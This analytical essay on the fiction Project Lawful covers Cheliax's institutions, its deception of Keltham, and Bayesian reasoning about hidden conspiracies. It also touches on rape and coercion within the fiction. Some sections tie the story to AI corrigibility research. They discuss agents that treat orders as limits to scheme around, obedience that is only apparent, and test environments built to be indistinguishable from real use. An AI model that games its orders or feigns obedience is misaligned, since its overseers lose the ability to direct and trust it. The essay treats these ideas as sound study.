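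The sale of souls removes another way to escape Hell. A sold soul goes to its buyer without the trial at which Nirvana's advocate would have argued for mercy. A wizard who thinks she has a 90% chance of going to Hell anyway gives up only the other 10% by selling, and a devil may offer her something she can enjoy for the rest of her life, such as a permanent ability to see magic. She might think this a good trade. The more thoroughly the state convinces people that they are damned, the less they will ask for their souls. Once she sells, the buyer is certain to get her soul, and she loses a reason to repent or to defect to a kinder church.

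Chelish officials coerce most of the project's researchers into selling their souls in exchange for that same magical sight. Souls are property in Hell and have market prices, and the souls of nine of the women working with Keltham become expensive enough for a minister in Osirion to notice.

To supply this market, the government tries to get as many citizens as possible to end up Lawful Evil. In this setting, abortion and infanticide count heavily towards damnation, and there is no cheap and reliable contraception. Hell therefore encourages casual sex in Cheliax, expecting unwanted pregnancies to follow. People in neighbouring countries have worked this out, and many now suspect that casual sex is Evil in itself. Another standard method is to accustom someone to willing partners who pretend to be reluctant, and then trick that person into committing a real rape.

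Asmodeus also needs capable administrators, and Cheliax promotes people for ability more than is usual in Golarion. In Paizo's version, ambitious people of low birth can readily find patrons, and the new nobles govern more effectively than the old ones did. In Project Lawful, the high priestess Aspexia Rugatonn reasons that if Carissa's talent were obvious, somebody would already have promoted her faster. Promotion also serves Asmodeus by giving the promoted person more people to dominate. The system can fail when rivals are able to advance by intrigue, because it then selects for intrigue, as it did in the old army.

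Women in Cheliax can get an education and serve in the army, as Carissa did. In most of Golarion, universities won't admit them and custom or law bars them from most careers. The glowfic setting is more sexist than Paizo's because its writers were interested in how economics and magic would shape the roles of men and women. But they decided that Hell would not be patriarchal, since devils have no gender and oppress people according to status. Educating and enlisting women roughly doubles Asmodeus's supply of wizards and officers. He is only partly responsible for this equality, because Cheliax was already among the most equal countries in the region before the civil war, when it followed Aroden. One unfortunate result is that people in more conservative countries associate women's rights with vice.

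### Obeying a god who can barely speak

All of these institutions depend on somebody knowing what Asmodeus wants. He can send a vision directly, which carries overtones that no human language has, or he can pass a message down through Hell, where each devil explains it to a younger and stupider one until the last puts it into words a mortal can follow. The wiser devils understand more of the message, but divine treaties restrict what they may say. The devils least restricted by these treaties choose the final wording, and they may not foresee how a human will read it.

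The first thread shows how Rugatonn deals with this when Hell sends orders about Carissa. The church and the queen may not take the initiative with her. They may instruct her if she asks, but they may not steer her into asking, and she must give up her will herself rather than have it taken from her. Rugatonn doesn't know why. She suspects an old contest between Asmodeus and the god Irori for Carissa's soul. Or the soul may have some hidden value that Carissa mustn't learn about, or Asmodeus may have a private preference about it that no mortal would understand. It's also possible that something useful is already happening and will finish if everyone leaves it alone.

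If the first guess is right, a clever priestess could win the contest for her god by arranging for Carissa to come asking for instruction. Rugatonn is tempted but dismisses the idea, because in each of the other cases the same cleverness might ruin something, while plain obedience is safe.

She also believes that a high priestess should do exactly what she is told, even when she can think of something better. Asmodeus has promised other gods that he will keep out of certain matters. If his priests habitually looked for ways round their orders, he would have to allow for that whenever he gave one, and his promises would be harder to keep. Strict obedience lets him make commitments he otherwise couldn't make.

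The weak point in this reasoning is the translation. If devils can garble a message, they can garble the order itself, and a priest who simply obeys will carry out a mistake. Rugatonn takes the garbling as a reason not to read meaning into details of wording, since nobody may have intended them. She is betting that Hell's translators make fewer serious errors than her ambitious priests do, and she may be right.

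Ratarion, a nobleman with the rank of paraduke, is talking to Carissa when Rugatonn warns him by telepathy not to say anything that might sound like correction. He works out that Carissa may be developing a useful theology of her own and immediately starts to encourage her, so Rugatonn has to stop him again. He thinks he understands the purpose of the order, and he nearly breaks it to serve that purpose.

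She thinks nearly everyone makes this error, treating orders as limits to work around or as clues to what Asmodeus "really" wants. To teach her priests better, she invented a parable about guiding a three-year-old through a dungeon full of traps using only a few words. The priests were to consider when they would want the child to follow instructions exactly, when to improvise, and when to guess at a deeper meaning. The parable had no effect, so she bought some three-year-olds, requisitioned a dungeon and made the priests try it. That didn't help either. She concludes that mortals who are told to obey adopt obedience as a goal, then start scheming to achieve more of it.

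She once tried calling the missing quality "corrigibility". Yudkowsky took the word from AI safety research, where it means an agent's disposition to accept direction and correction without resisting. The book also applies it to machines. The post *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* takes its sense of the word from dath ilan's plans to build a limited AI in an emergency, with as many safeguards as people there could think of.

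Rugatonn's case reverses the problem that worries AI researchers, in which people try to steer a machine that may become much more intelligent than they are. In Cheliax the more intelligent party, Asmodeus, gives the orders, and he has trouble because he can say so little. In both cases, a helper who acts on a confident guess about someone else's wishes is dangerous, especially when whoever gives the orders can't step in quickly.

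Her complaint about obedience as a goal also bears on current proposals for AI. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI model's only goal. Rugatonn's priests show how that might go wrong if the model learned to pursue obedience as cleverly as Ratarion does. But the proposed model would aim to keep particular people able to guide and correct it, and dodging their instructions would defeat that aim. This doesn't settle whether training can produce such a model. Cheliax tried to instill obedience through punishment, and mostly produced people who are good at appearing obedient.

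Rugatonn's ideal also differs from the paralysis that ruined the army, whose officers couldn't act without orders. She follows orders where she has them, uses her own judgement everywhere else, and restrains her considerable ambition. Almost nobody in Golarion combines these qualities, which is why she came to lead the church and why she worries about what will happen to it after her death. Much later, when someone in Cheliax explains corrigibility as well as she could have, she loses her composure, which she rarely does.

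## Why Cheliax deceives Keltham, and how it stages a milder country

Rugatonn is good at interpreting Asmodeus's orders, but he can give her very few about Keltham, the young man from dath ilan. So mortals have to decide what to do with Keltham, and they have about a day before he starts asking awkward questions.

### The first two days

Cheliax's opportunity comes from an unplanned misunderstanding. In his first conversation with Carissa, which TV Tropes quotes, Keltham compares his arrival to a glitch and says it may offer huge profits nobody has tried for. Carissa suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan, so that he can collect people's souls when they die instead of letting them cease to exist. Keltham is delighted and says this is exactly the sort of thing he means.

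Carissa isn't lying, since she hopes to go to Hell herself. Keltham's world has no afterlives, and its people freeze as many of the dying as they can to avoid losing them for good, so any afterlife sounds like wonderful news to him. He is right that Asmodeus collects souls, but he has imagined the rest, and the Chelish need to keep him from finding out how wrong he is.

The Worldwound is a bad place to deceive Keltham. Other countries have forces there, and according to a note on Glowfic Wiki, the treaty doesn't let Cheliax kidnap even its own people. Keltham could walk to another fort and ask what the neighbours think of Asmodeus. His hosts soon teleport him to a comfortable villa in Cheliax.

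The next few hours look frantic in the wiki's fan-made table of contents, which gives the closing words of each chapter. That evening somebody demands an emergency meeting. The next morning, before breakfast, a chapter ends with "STOP IGNORING URGENT REPORTS", so the Chelish bureaucracy is evidently struggling. By lunch, more than 90,000 words into the story, the conversation has reached "What does happen in Hell, exactly?" The people who must answer have had one night to prepare.

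### Why not use force?

Cheliax routinely tortures people and can read minds, which raises the question of why it doesn't lock Keltham up and take what he knows. Keltham learned science at school and has read a lot of dath ilani fiction about people who start industrial revolutions from nothing, with technical details such as how to make sulphuric acid. He might give Cheliax cheaper steel and cheaper spellsilver, a metal that wizards need to make magic items. Later he learns to mass-produce diamonds, which powerful spells consume. All this would be very useful to a state that plans to conquer the world. One stretch of the story carries the content warning "happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil".

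But an interrogator has to know what to ask. One evening, about two weeks after his arrival, Keltham rushes through atoms, chemical bonds, acids, light and heat. He doesn't expect his students to follow, but he wants them to know which subjects exist so that they can ask about them later. An interrogator would start without that list. Mind-reading wouldn't solve the problem either, because the spell Carissa used picks up only surface thoughts. She would see whatever he happened to be thinking about, in terms she had never learned.

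Some of Keltham's ideas are easy to pass on. On the same evening, he suggests that Golarion's forges could save fuel by warming the coal and air before burning them, because cold coal and air absorb some of the fire's heat. A smith could run the hot exhaust past the incoming air, or start the warming with a fire elemental, a magical creature that people in Golarion already use to heat water. A torturer could get that much out of him in an afternoon. But Keltham warns the class that none of it will work on the first try. The researchers' real job is to learn how to try things, see what happened and adjust until a process works, which takes a willing teacher and a lot of practice.

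Cheliax also wants discoveries that Keltham hasn't made yet. He hopes to use Prestidigitation, a household spell, to get around the ordinary limits of chemistry, which nobody in dath ilan could have tried because it has no magic. Torture can't extract a discovery from someone who hasn't made it, as Queen Abrogail knows from experience. She once threatened a powerful wizard with elaborate torments unless the Worldwound was closed within a year, thinking the country's wizards might just be lazy, but they had no idea how to close it.

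Threats would also work poorly on Keltham, who would accept a broken arm rather than hand over his shoes. His hosts can't know this on the first day, but they would find out quickly if they tried to extort him.

Cheliax could instead tell Keltham the truth and offer him a very high price. He would almost certainly refuse, since when he does learn about Hell, he starts planning to destroy creation if he can't end Hell. So if Cheliax is determined to have his help, deceiving him is probably its best chance. But the deception is also dangerous, because once he has escaped to Osirion, he expects he may have to wipe out a large part of Cheliax at any time.

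### The contract

Keltham thinks of himself as a businessman, and by the time of the chemistry lecture he and Cheliax have an interim contract. After explaining his ideas about forges, he reminds everyone that nobody in Cheliax may use them without paying the project enormous royalties. The staff must also keep the ideas reasonably secret, so that the project can profit for longer before Chaotic people copy them without paying.

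Cheliax can sign Keltham's royalty agreement honestly and will follow it to the letter, so the royalties are one of the few things around him that he can rightly trust. But he has bargained carefully over the price without knowing what kind of country is buying. The terms he mentions cover payment and secrecy, and none of them limits what Cheliax does with the steel. Its army could equip itself for an invasion and pay him the correct royalty on every sword.

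The secrecy clause helps his deceivers even more. It gives Keltham a good commercial reason to live behind guards and rarely meet outsiders, and he agreed to it himself. Without that reason, he ought to wonder why he lives this way.

### What he may know

In an announcement of the story, Iarwain warned that Keltham's new friends may not have been "entirely frank" about what Asmodeus wants, what Evil really is or what sort of place Hell is. They don't hide the names, though. Keltham knows that he is in a Lawful Evil country whose people usually go to Hell. The staff conceal what this means:

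| Subject | What Keltham may learn | What the staff hide |
|---|---|---|
| Asmodeus | He is the country's god and keeps his contracts | He wants tyranny and slavery |
| Evil | It includes selfishness | It also includes hurting people, which the state encourages |
| Hell | Most Chelish people go there when they die | Devils torture them |
| Life in Cheliax | Women can study magic and join the army | Slavery, torture and punishment for heretical thoughts |
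| Magic | Cantrips and other useful spells | Many spells that he first reads about in Osirion |
| Other countries | They exist, and some help at the Worldwound | What they think of Cheliax |

Cheliax sensibly tells Keltham the names, so he won't catch anyone in a lie if a visitor mentions Hell or a book calls Asmodeus Evil. Somebody from Earth would run from a country that introduced itself this way, but the names don't have the same associations for Keltham. His world has hidden its early history from nearly everyone, so he has also never read about the kind of government he is now working for.

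### Setting the stage

The Chelish begin by controlling where Keltham lives. The project starts in the villa and later moves to a fortress under a Forbiddance, a spell that blocks teleportation, so nobody can arrive unannounced. When Keltham wants to meet people who make and sell metal, the staff plan to bring metalworkers to him and build a very large forge on site. This is convenient for his research, and it means he doesn't need to visit a Chelish town.

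The Chelish also control whom Keltham talks to. His students are young wizards, several of whom know the academy at Ostenso, a Chelish city. Growing up in a country where showing the wrong feeling was dangerous has trained them well for the deception, and one early chapter ends with the observation that "they all have good poker faces".

The language barrier also helps Cheliax at first. Keltham speaks only Baseline, the language of dath ilan, which no native of Golarion speaks. He needs a translation spell to hold a conversation or read a book, and the spells wear off. His hosts supply the books. Two weeks in, his knowledge of Golarion's metalworking comes from skimming a couple of them.

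The staff can talk secretly in front of Keltham by sending each other silent magical messages. They can also ask the guards, whom everyone calls Security, to pass a message to one person and copy it to another. A student who isn't sure how to react can ask for help in the middle of a lesson. Because officials are reading her mind, she can't safely plan to warn him.

### Living in alterCheliax

These precautions keep unwanted information from reaching Keltham, but he asks questions all day, and prepared lies would soon run out. A burglar posing as a plumber can memorise the name of a company, but if the householder asks him which boiler to buy, he needs to know something about plumbing.

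The staff therefore share an imaginary country, alterCheliax, which has the same name, god and geography but treats people much better. Each of them has an imaginary self who lives there. When Keltham does something unexpected, they ask themselves what that self would say.

They need it during the chemistry lecture, for example, when Keltham jokes that four-year-olds in dath ilan master all this within minutes, and that nobody hears from the failures again, but there is meat for lunch the next day. The students can tell he isn't serious, though they think this wouldn't be a bad way to run a country. Peranza, one of the researchers, wishes he wouldn't say such things, and silently asks Asmodia whether alterPeranza would tell him so.

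Asmodia doesn't let Peranza complain about the joke. Peranza probably minds it because she wants dath ilan to be different from Cheliax. AlterPeranza comes from a nicer place and has less need to believe in a better one, so she wouldn't mind as much. The complaint would have sounded kind, and an inattentive supervisor might have approved it for that reason. Asmodia sees that the strength of Peranza's feeling could reveal something about the country she really comes from.

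Some questions get less careful treatment. Keltham likes to practise probability on examples from daily life, and one exercise involves students who cheat on a mathematics test. Carissa has never attended a normal school, so she has to imagine one. She decides that the suggested rate of cheating would do for alterCheliax, though it might be a little higher there because students wouldn't be whipped for it. She doesn't know whether schools in Taldor, another country, whip cheats.

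### Who decides what

Asmodia keeps the deception consistent. Other people ask her what their imaginary selves would do, and she reprimands anyone who gets it wrong. Carissa can overrule her and decides which risks the staff may take. Security carries the messages and deals with practical matters.

Ione's position is odd because she serves Nethys, the mad god who sees everything, and Keltham knows it. This lets her be fairly honest with him. When he lectures for an hour past dinnertime and wonders why she didn't warn him, he already knows that no follower of Nethys would let dinner interrupt an explanation of how the universe works.

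Ione also thinks she understands alterCheliax better than the others do. In one lesson, she banters with Keltham about whether everybody is conspiring against him, and Asmodia sends her a silent reprimand. Ione replies that Asmodeans don't understand the world they are trying to fake. She argues that people who don't risk torture for asking a wrong question will sometimes ask a cheeky one, and that Keltham will notice if nobody around him ever dares to be clever.

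Carissa sides with Asmodia, saying that her earlier refusal to let Ione have a very similar conversation obviously covered this one too. Ione has treated the order as devils treat a contract, obeying only its exact words. Carissa threatens to have Ione turned to stone if the project fails. She adds that she will put the statue somewhere useful in case it explodes, which is how Ione learns that Nethys's curse may make her explode if she goes too long without reading.

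Ione says she will obey, although she thinks Carissa is making a fatal mistake. Carissa's case is reasonable, since people who override orders whenever they feel clever are hard to work with, as Rugatonn would agree, and one careless joke could ruin everything. But when Ione complained that Asmodeans can't imagine a place where it is safe to say the wrong thing, Carissa threatened to petrify her, which lends the complaint some support. The system works better than the old Chelish army, because Ione can at least tell her superior that she is wrong. It still gives the other researchers little reason to volunteer the same kind of advice.

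### Changing Keltham

Even a successful deception would have to end eventually, and Cheliax would still want Keltham afterwards. Its second aim is therefore to change his morals so that he would stay after learning the truth. If he became Evil enough, Hell would also have a good claim to his soul.

Keltham looks like a promising candidate for corruption. He believes that dath ilan undervalued him for being selfish, and in Cheliax he meets people who regard selfishness as normal. They call it Evil, a label he can accept without agreeing to hurt anybody. His hosts can then try to lead him gradually from looking after himself to not caring what happens to others.

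The plan depends partly on sexually coercing women on the staff. Officials hope this will lead Keltham from play between willing partners into real abuse. Iarwain explained that such practices are meant to get people to hurt somebody and so be damned.

Corrupting Keltham is hard to reconcile with keeping him working. The staff must show him a country where people treat each other decently so that he keeps working, but corrupting him requires getting him used to cruelty, and every step gives him another chance to wonder what sort of place he is in. Tricking him into a terrible act might damn him, but it wouldn't make him approve of it. He is also scrupulous about promises, so he would probably react badly to learning that he had been lied to for months. Cheliax would have to change that trait too, even though it makes him such a reliable business partner.

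### What the pretence costs

Cheliax has the difficult task of keeping Keltham secret from the rest of the world while also preventing him from learning about it. Glowfic Wiki notes that Carissa wears his shirt at one point, which is terrible for security. Soul prices are another leak. They alerted the minister in Osirion, though he learns nothing from them about Pilar or Ione.

The staff also can't whip students for stupid answers, as they usually would, and even punishments that Keltham never sees can do damage. When an official named Subirachs punishes Carissa by having a man rape her, Queen Abrogail is furious. According to TV Tropes, Abrogail has no objection to the act itself and thinks Carissa deserved to suffer. But Carissa has to stay affectionate and relaxed with Keltham, and this punishment could have endangered the deception in several ways. Abrogail demands to know why nobody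 tried a pit of venomous spiders instead. Fuller would have expected such mistakes from people whose job is to hurt others.

Most awkwardly, the deceivers have to become good at Keltham's way of thinking. Asmodia can't predict what he will notice unless she learns to reason as he does, so she has to take his lessons seriously, including the ones on self-deception, which are very dangerous for a Chelish student.

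Keeping up alterCheliax is risky for the same reason. All day the researchers have to imagine a kinder version of their country and work out how its people would feel. To play her part, Peranza must notice whenever her own reaction is different, usually because of something Cheliax has done to her. Cheliax reads people's minds to stop them from making such comparisons, but now her work requires them. After Asmodia explains why the joke bothered her, Peranza tells herself that everything is fine, and that she just needs to never think anything ever again.

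## Why a trained reasoner stays deceived

It occurs to Keltham early that everyone around him might be lying. He calls this possibility the Conspiracy and wonders about it aloud during parts of his lessons. According to the contents list on Glowfic Wiki, a chapter set on his second morning ends with the remark that if you look for "enough tiny signs like that, you will eventually find some". This is sensible advice, because anyone who examines a thousand details of a new country will find a few odd ones even if everybody is honest. It also helps his hosts, because it can lead him to dismiss real signs of their deception.

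### The missing spell book

Keltham uses one of his own suspicions as a teaching example. He had asked Ione for a compendium of cleric spells, which he thinks would cover half the economically important magic. She told him the book existed but somebody had already checked it out.

Keltham compares two worlds. In the Conspiracy world, the library has plenty of books on spells, and the government is stalling while it prints one without the spells it wants to hide. He thinks there is a 75% chance of getting Ione's answer in that world, rather than 100%, because the government might already have an altered copy ready to give him. In the Ordinary world, Ione is telling the truth about a poorly stocked library. That would be very improbable in dath ilan, but here he guesses 30%.

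Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 75% divided by 30%, or 2.5, so Ione's answer should multiply Keltham's odds of the Conspiracy against the Ordinary world by 2.5. If he started at one chance in a thousand, he should now be at about one in 400, which isn't much to worry about.

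Before giving his own figures, Keltham asks the students to close their eyes and raise a hand to show how likely it is that an unusual book is out on loan, with all the way up meaning certain. One student wonders whether she may lie about this. The students are silently told that they may overstate how common it is, and most raise their hands about halfway.

If Keltham replaced his 30% with their 50%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.5. This hardly matters for a single clue, but ten independent clues with a ratio of 2.5 would take him from 0.1% to about 91%, while ten with a ratio of 1.5 would take him only to about 5%. Without denying anything he saw, the students have tried to change his idea of what an honest library is like, which is harder for him to check.

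Meritxell, one of the quickest students, offers a cleverer defence, saying that if she were running a conspiracy, she wouldn't have told Keltham about Ione's magical library powers. He agrees that this is a fair point but excludes it from the exercise because he wants the class to use only the numbers on the wall.

### Oddities with other explanations

At lunch that day, Carissa, Ione and Pilar left together, supposedly to have an invisibility spell copied. Keltham noticed that they were the three most obviously special of the eleven young women in the group. If three of the eleven had left at random, the chance of it being those three would be 1 in 165. When he mentions this in class, Ione roughly estimates the odds and expects trouble from a senior Security officer.

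The trouble may be unnecessary. Keltham should have counted the coincidence as strong evidence of a secret meeting, but he was using it to test another idea, which he says is too weird to discuss. He was presumably thinking of "tropes". He has been wondering on and off whether events around him follow the conventions of fiction, in which the special girls would naturally leave together.

Other oddities are real features of Cheliax. In *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, Keltham is surprised that his students don't recognise 479,001,600, the number of ways to order twelve things, because he expects wizards to need it. He wonders whether Cheliax teaches this kind of counting only for use in spells, and adds this to his other questions about why they are so inconsistent. He then asks an easier question. If four people stand in a random line and the second gets eight sweets,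 how many should each expect on average? They immediately answer two, because each person is second a quarter of the time. He wanted them to go through all 24 possible orders, and he begins to suspect that Chelish schools also emphasise guessing the right answer to a spell problem over proving it.

Carissa has decided not to have the students fake anything here. If they pretended to be bad at maths, their mistakes wouldn't fit together the way real gaps in knowledge do, and Keltham might notice. Their actual education is strange, but it will make more sense to him the more he learns about it. She thinks he is almost certainly getting suspicious anyway.

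### A hundred million false birds

Keltham's best check on his hosts starts when he doubts a figure from class and asks whether it's true that one bird in a thousand in the area isn't a real bird. The students aren't sure, but the figure doesn't sound badly wrong to them. Where wizards gather, a bird might be a spy in magical disguise, a wizard's familiar (a magical animal companion), or an animal trained for magical spying.

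Keltham does a rough calculation in his head:

1. Dath ilan has around 100 billion birds, and Golarion might have a similar number.
2. If one in a thousand is false, Golarion has 100 million spies and familiars.
3. Golarion has about 1 billion people.
4. So either a tenth of the population has one false bird each, or one person in a hundred has ten.

Neither seems likely. Perhaps Golarion has far fewer birds. Or perhaps it has far more people than anyone has told Keltham about, in which case a conspiracy could put many more resources into fooling him.

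The students are amazed that dath ilan has 100 billion birds, and they assure Keltham that wizards don't average ten bird spies each. One of them then suggests that they were really estimating the chance that a bird is a familiar if it lands on a windowsill at the Ostenso academy and watches you. Keltham is right to accept this. If 10 million birds live near wizards and one in a thousand of those is false, there are only 10,000 false birds, which Golarion's wizards could easily supply.

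It seems nobody was lying about the birds. The students had answered a slightly different question from the one he asked, as honest people often do. His check was good and caught an ordinary sampling error.

Ione asks whether there was some answer that would have exposed them all, and Keltham tells her about the hidden population. She says she wasn't expecting her question to have a real answer. He replies that of course she would say that if she were in on the Conspiracy. He is joking, but the point is sound, because an innocent Ione and a guilty one would both act surprised. Her surprise therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and he can't learn anything from it. He decides that the subject could go on for ever and returns to the maths.

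### Asmodia's sum

Just after this exchange, Asmodia silently reprimands Ione. She fears Keltham may believe that people are twice as likely to ask him about conspiracies if there is one. Starting from a probability of 0.1%, she calculates that ten such remarks would take him to more than 100%. She sees that this can't be right, but tells Ione to stop anyway.

Her mistake is to double the probability when she should double the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and ten doublings multiply the first number by 1,024:

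| Suspicious remarks | Doubling the probability | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 51.2% | 512 to 999 | 34% |
| 10 | 102.4% | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |
| 14 | 1,638.4% | 16,384 to 999 | 94% |

The two methods give almost the same answer while the probability is small, so her mistake is easy to miss. She still has reason to worry under the correct method, because after ten remarks Keltham would think the Conspiracy slightly more likely than not, and after fourteen he would be nearly convinced.

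When Ione protests that Asmodeans don't understand the world they are faking, she is in effect disputing the likelihood ratio. Suppose the chance that someone jokes about a conspiracy in a given week is 60% in an honest group and 30% in a group of frightened liars. Then a joke halves the odds of a conspiracy, and a week without one multiplies them by 70/40, or 1.75, so Asmodia's ban on jokes would make Keltham more suspicious every week. Ione may well be right, but she grew up in Cheliax too, and nobody on the staff has much experience of the kind of place they are arguing about.

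### Copying honest people

If the staff imitated an honest country perfectly, everything Keltham saw would be equally probable in the Conspiracy world and the Ordinary one. All his likelihood ratios would be 1, and he would finish with the odds he started with. The same would be true of the best reasoner in dath ilan. The staff are trying to achieve such an imitation with alterCheliax, much as AI researchers try to make a test environment indistinguishable from real use.

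In class, Keltham often sees nearly what he would see in a decent school. Yaisa, one of the students, gets a conditional probability wrong when everybody else gets it right. She finds this more horrifying than a recent armed attack, but she smiles as if nothing had happened. To Keltham, she looks like a student taking a small mistake well.

Keltham is also easier to fool because he is a foreigner. Something odd may be a sign of deception or just how Golarion works, and he has never seen an honest part of Golarion for long enough to tell. With the spell book, he allowed for this by raising the probability of a very unlikely event to 30%. Had he kept a dath ilani figure of, say, 5%, the likelihood ratio would have been 15. The allowance was reasonable, but it weakens almost every clue he has, and much of his information about how large to make it comes from the people he suspects.

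### A dozen witnesses who share one source

Keltham has the students close their eyes so they can't copy each other's answers. This would work in dath ilan, but in Cheliax the students can receive silent magical instructions with their eyes shut. Keltham should have remembered this, because he has his students use the same magic to send him their answers without spoiling the problem for the rest of the class.

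Suppose ten students each give an answer that is twice as likely if the library is honest. If they answered independently, their answers would multiply the odds of honesty by 1,024. If one instruction decided all ten answers, they would provide no more evidence than a single answer. Keltham notices that the students' raised hands agree more than he expected, but he carries on with the lesson.

Keltham's hosts also supply his books, so finding the same claim in a book and in a student's answer doesn't give him two independent sources. Similarly, if a dozen strange things about his students all come from one strange school system, he shouldn't count them as a dozen separate clues against Cheliax. Asmodia's ten doublings also assume that each remark is independent evidence.

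### The missing hypothesis

In the spell-book example, Keltham imagines a fairly mild Conspiracy, in which the government is "generally trying to keep me and my capabilities under control". A decent government might do this with a stranger who knew how to transform its economy. He also considers that Ione might have hidden the book only because she wasn't sure what she was allowed to show him. So he could become certain that Cheliax was hiding spells and still think he was working for good but nervous people.

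Cheliax tortures its citizens, wants them damned and intends to use Keltham's work for conquest. For months this hypothesis doesn't occur to him, because he knows that the country is Evil but not everything the word covers there.

Keltham's method makes it easy to overlook an explanation that he hasn't considered. He tells the class that he works with the odds between two hypotheses because a plain probability would require him to consider every other explanation, such as the god Cayden Cailean having taken over Ione's mind. This is a sensible way to teach, but a doctor who compares only flu and a cold can correctly conclude that flu fits better and still miss that the patient has malaria.

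Keltham could reserve some probability for explanations he hasn't thought of, but he can't say what an unknown explanation predicts, so evidence can't easily raise its probability. His theory about tropes makes definite predictions, so it gains probability when they match what he sees.

### What he stands to lose

Keltham also badly wants his new life to be real. Later, when he is first under the spell Owl's Wisdom, he realises that his plan for 144 children would have failed at home. He would probably have been disappointed, with a fairly ordinary job and one child or none. In Cheliax he has a promising business, attentive students and several women who seem to want him, none of which is real if the Conspiracy hypothesis is true.

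The staff know how useful Keltham's affection is. During the maths lesson, Carissa considers letting herself fall behind. Keltham might then think she was too stupid to be a ringleader, but he might also become less attached to her, so she decides to pay attention. Some of the other women aren't attracted to him. According to TV Tropes, their superiors treat this purely as a question of acting ability.

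Keltham often weighs the clues that reach him well, but he doesn't go looking for ones that could end his happiness. A man who suspects that his wife is having an affair may likewise judge each of her late evenings at the office fairly and still never call the office. The narration, in a passage that TV Tropes quotes, describes Keltham as "noticeably less reflective" than the average dath ilani and also easier to make happy, which makes him an especially good target for Cheliax.

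### True statements from people with something to hide

Some of what Keltham hears is accurate. When he asks each student for a conditional probability from real life, Pilar keeps thinking of examples she can't write down, such as the chance that somebody in Ostenso is a spy for Lastwall. She finally gives him the chance that she comes in the top tenth of her class, given that she comes in the top two-thirds. She doesn't mention that she knows this figure because the rankings decide who punishes whom.

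Her answer is filtered evidence, a problem Yudkowsky explained in his 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* In his example, a coin is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips regardless of the results, each head doubles the odds of the heads bias, and you should favour it by 8 to 1. If they were reporting every head and leaving out the tails, the other seven flips were tails, and you should favour the tails bias by 16 to 1. The report is the same in both cases, so you need to know how the speaker chose which flips to include.

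Women in Cheliax really can study magic, and the government really does honour contracts. Keltham ought to ask what else his hosts would be telling him if everything were fine. For example, people who expected a pleasant afterlife would probably talk about it in detail without much prompting.

The essay's speaker never lies, but Cheliax does. The students exaggerated how often books are out on loan, and Carissa made up the excuse about the invisibility spell. A listener can learn something from what a truthful speaker leaves out, but may learn nothing from one who would also say "heads" after seeing tails.

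The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) how much influence someone can have without lying. In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant. A judge wants to get each case right and will convict if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but must truthfully tell the judge both the method and the result.

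A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions in every hundred defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate one, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing and makes no errors of reasoning, but the verdicts are right only 70 times in a hundred, which is no better than ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everybody.

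Like the prosecutor, Cheliax chooses what Keltham can investigate. It only has to keep his suspicion below the point where he would stop work or insist on leaving. It can tell him some unflattering things, such as that the country is Evil, as long as they don't raise his suspicion to that point.

But Keltham is worse off than the judge, who knows the rules and can rely on the reports. When the judge thinks guilt is 50% likely, half of those defendants are guilty, whereas Keltham may keep assigning a tiny probability to something true. Cheliax is more vulnerable than the prosecutor in one respect, because nobody guarantees its honesty. Once Keltham decides that his hosts lie whenever it suits them, he can ignore everything they tell him, and they lose their influence over him.

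### What would have helped

Keltham already knows how to check things without trusting anybody, but he was much less thorough about checking the country he was living in. In *happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*, he mentions that shortly after arriving he rubbed his hands together to see if they got warm, which tested whether dath ilan's theory of heat still applied without relying on his hosts. He also asks his students to signal if they can't do an exercise, though he expects they all can, on the principle "why trust what you can cheaply verify".

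The obvious remedy was to consult somebody whom Cheliax didn't control. In *keltham in Osirion; Project Lawful does a pivot*, Keltham goes through a library's spell books to see if Cheliax left out anything obvious, and finds that it left out a lot. In one visit he learns roughly what he had wondered about when Ione couldn't lend him the compendium. The Osirians wouldn't need to be especially honest, because they have their own interests, and two governments that haven't coordinated their lies are unlikely to hide the same spells.

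Cheliax could have refused to let Keltham travel and cited his own secrecy agreement as the reason, but the refusal would still have been evidence of a conspiracy. If an honest government would refuse 30% of the time and a dishonest one 90%, a refusal would triple the odds of a conspiracy.

He could also have asked more questions like the one about birds, which the staff had no prepared answer to. Every number they gave him had to fit all the others. If a liar makes twenty factual claims, there are 190 pairs that might conflict, and with a hundred claims there are 4,950. An honest person doesn't have to keep track, because true claims can't contradict each other. Honest people do make mistakes, as the students did, so one contradiction proves little. But honest mistakes shouldn't all favor the same side, so he should worry if the corrections always make Cheliax look better.

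These questions would work best on people who couldn't confer. Keltham would again have to leave the fortress to find someone the staff's silent messages couldn't reach.

Fixing his tests in advance would also have helped Keltham. With the spell book, he describes comparing the two worlds only after Ione had answered, when it is easy to be generous. He could have written down his estimates before asking, along with the result that would make him look for outside help. He also shouldn't have shown his estimates to the suspects. After the lecture, his hosts know which clue he noticed, how much weight he gave it and what he expects of an honest library. Carissa is miserable throughout the lecture and wishes they had been sent a stupid dath ilani, but she sees that she is going to lose unless she learns this material very thoroughly.

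Keltham's worst mistake may be that he neglects the stakes. Even a 0.1% chance that the Conspiracy is real justifies going to great trouble to test for it. If helping it would ruin a billion lives, a one-in-a-thousand chance that he is helping it means a million ruined lives on average. Spending a few days in a neighbouring country would be a small burden by comparison. Keltham reasons this way later, when he is thinking about destroying creation. He doesn't do so here partly because the conspiracy he imagines is much milder than the real one.

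### Did the authors make him careless?

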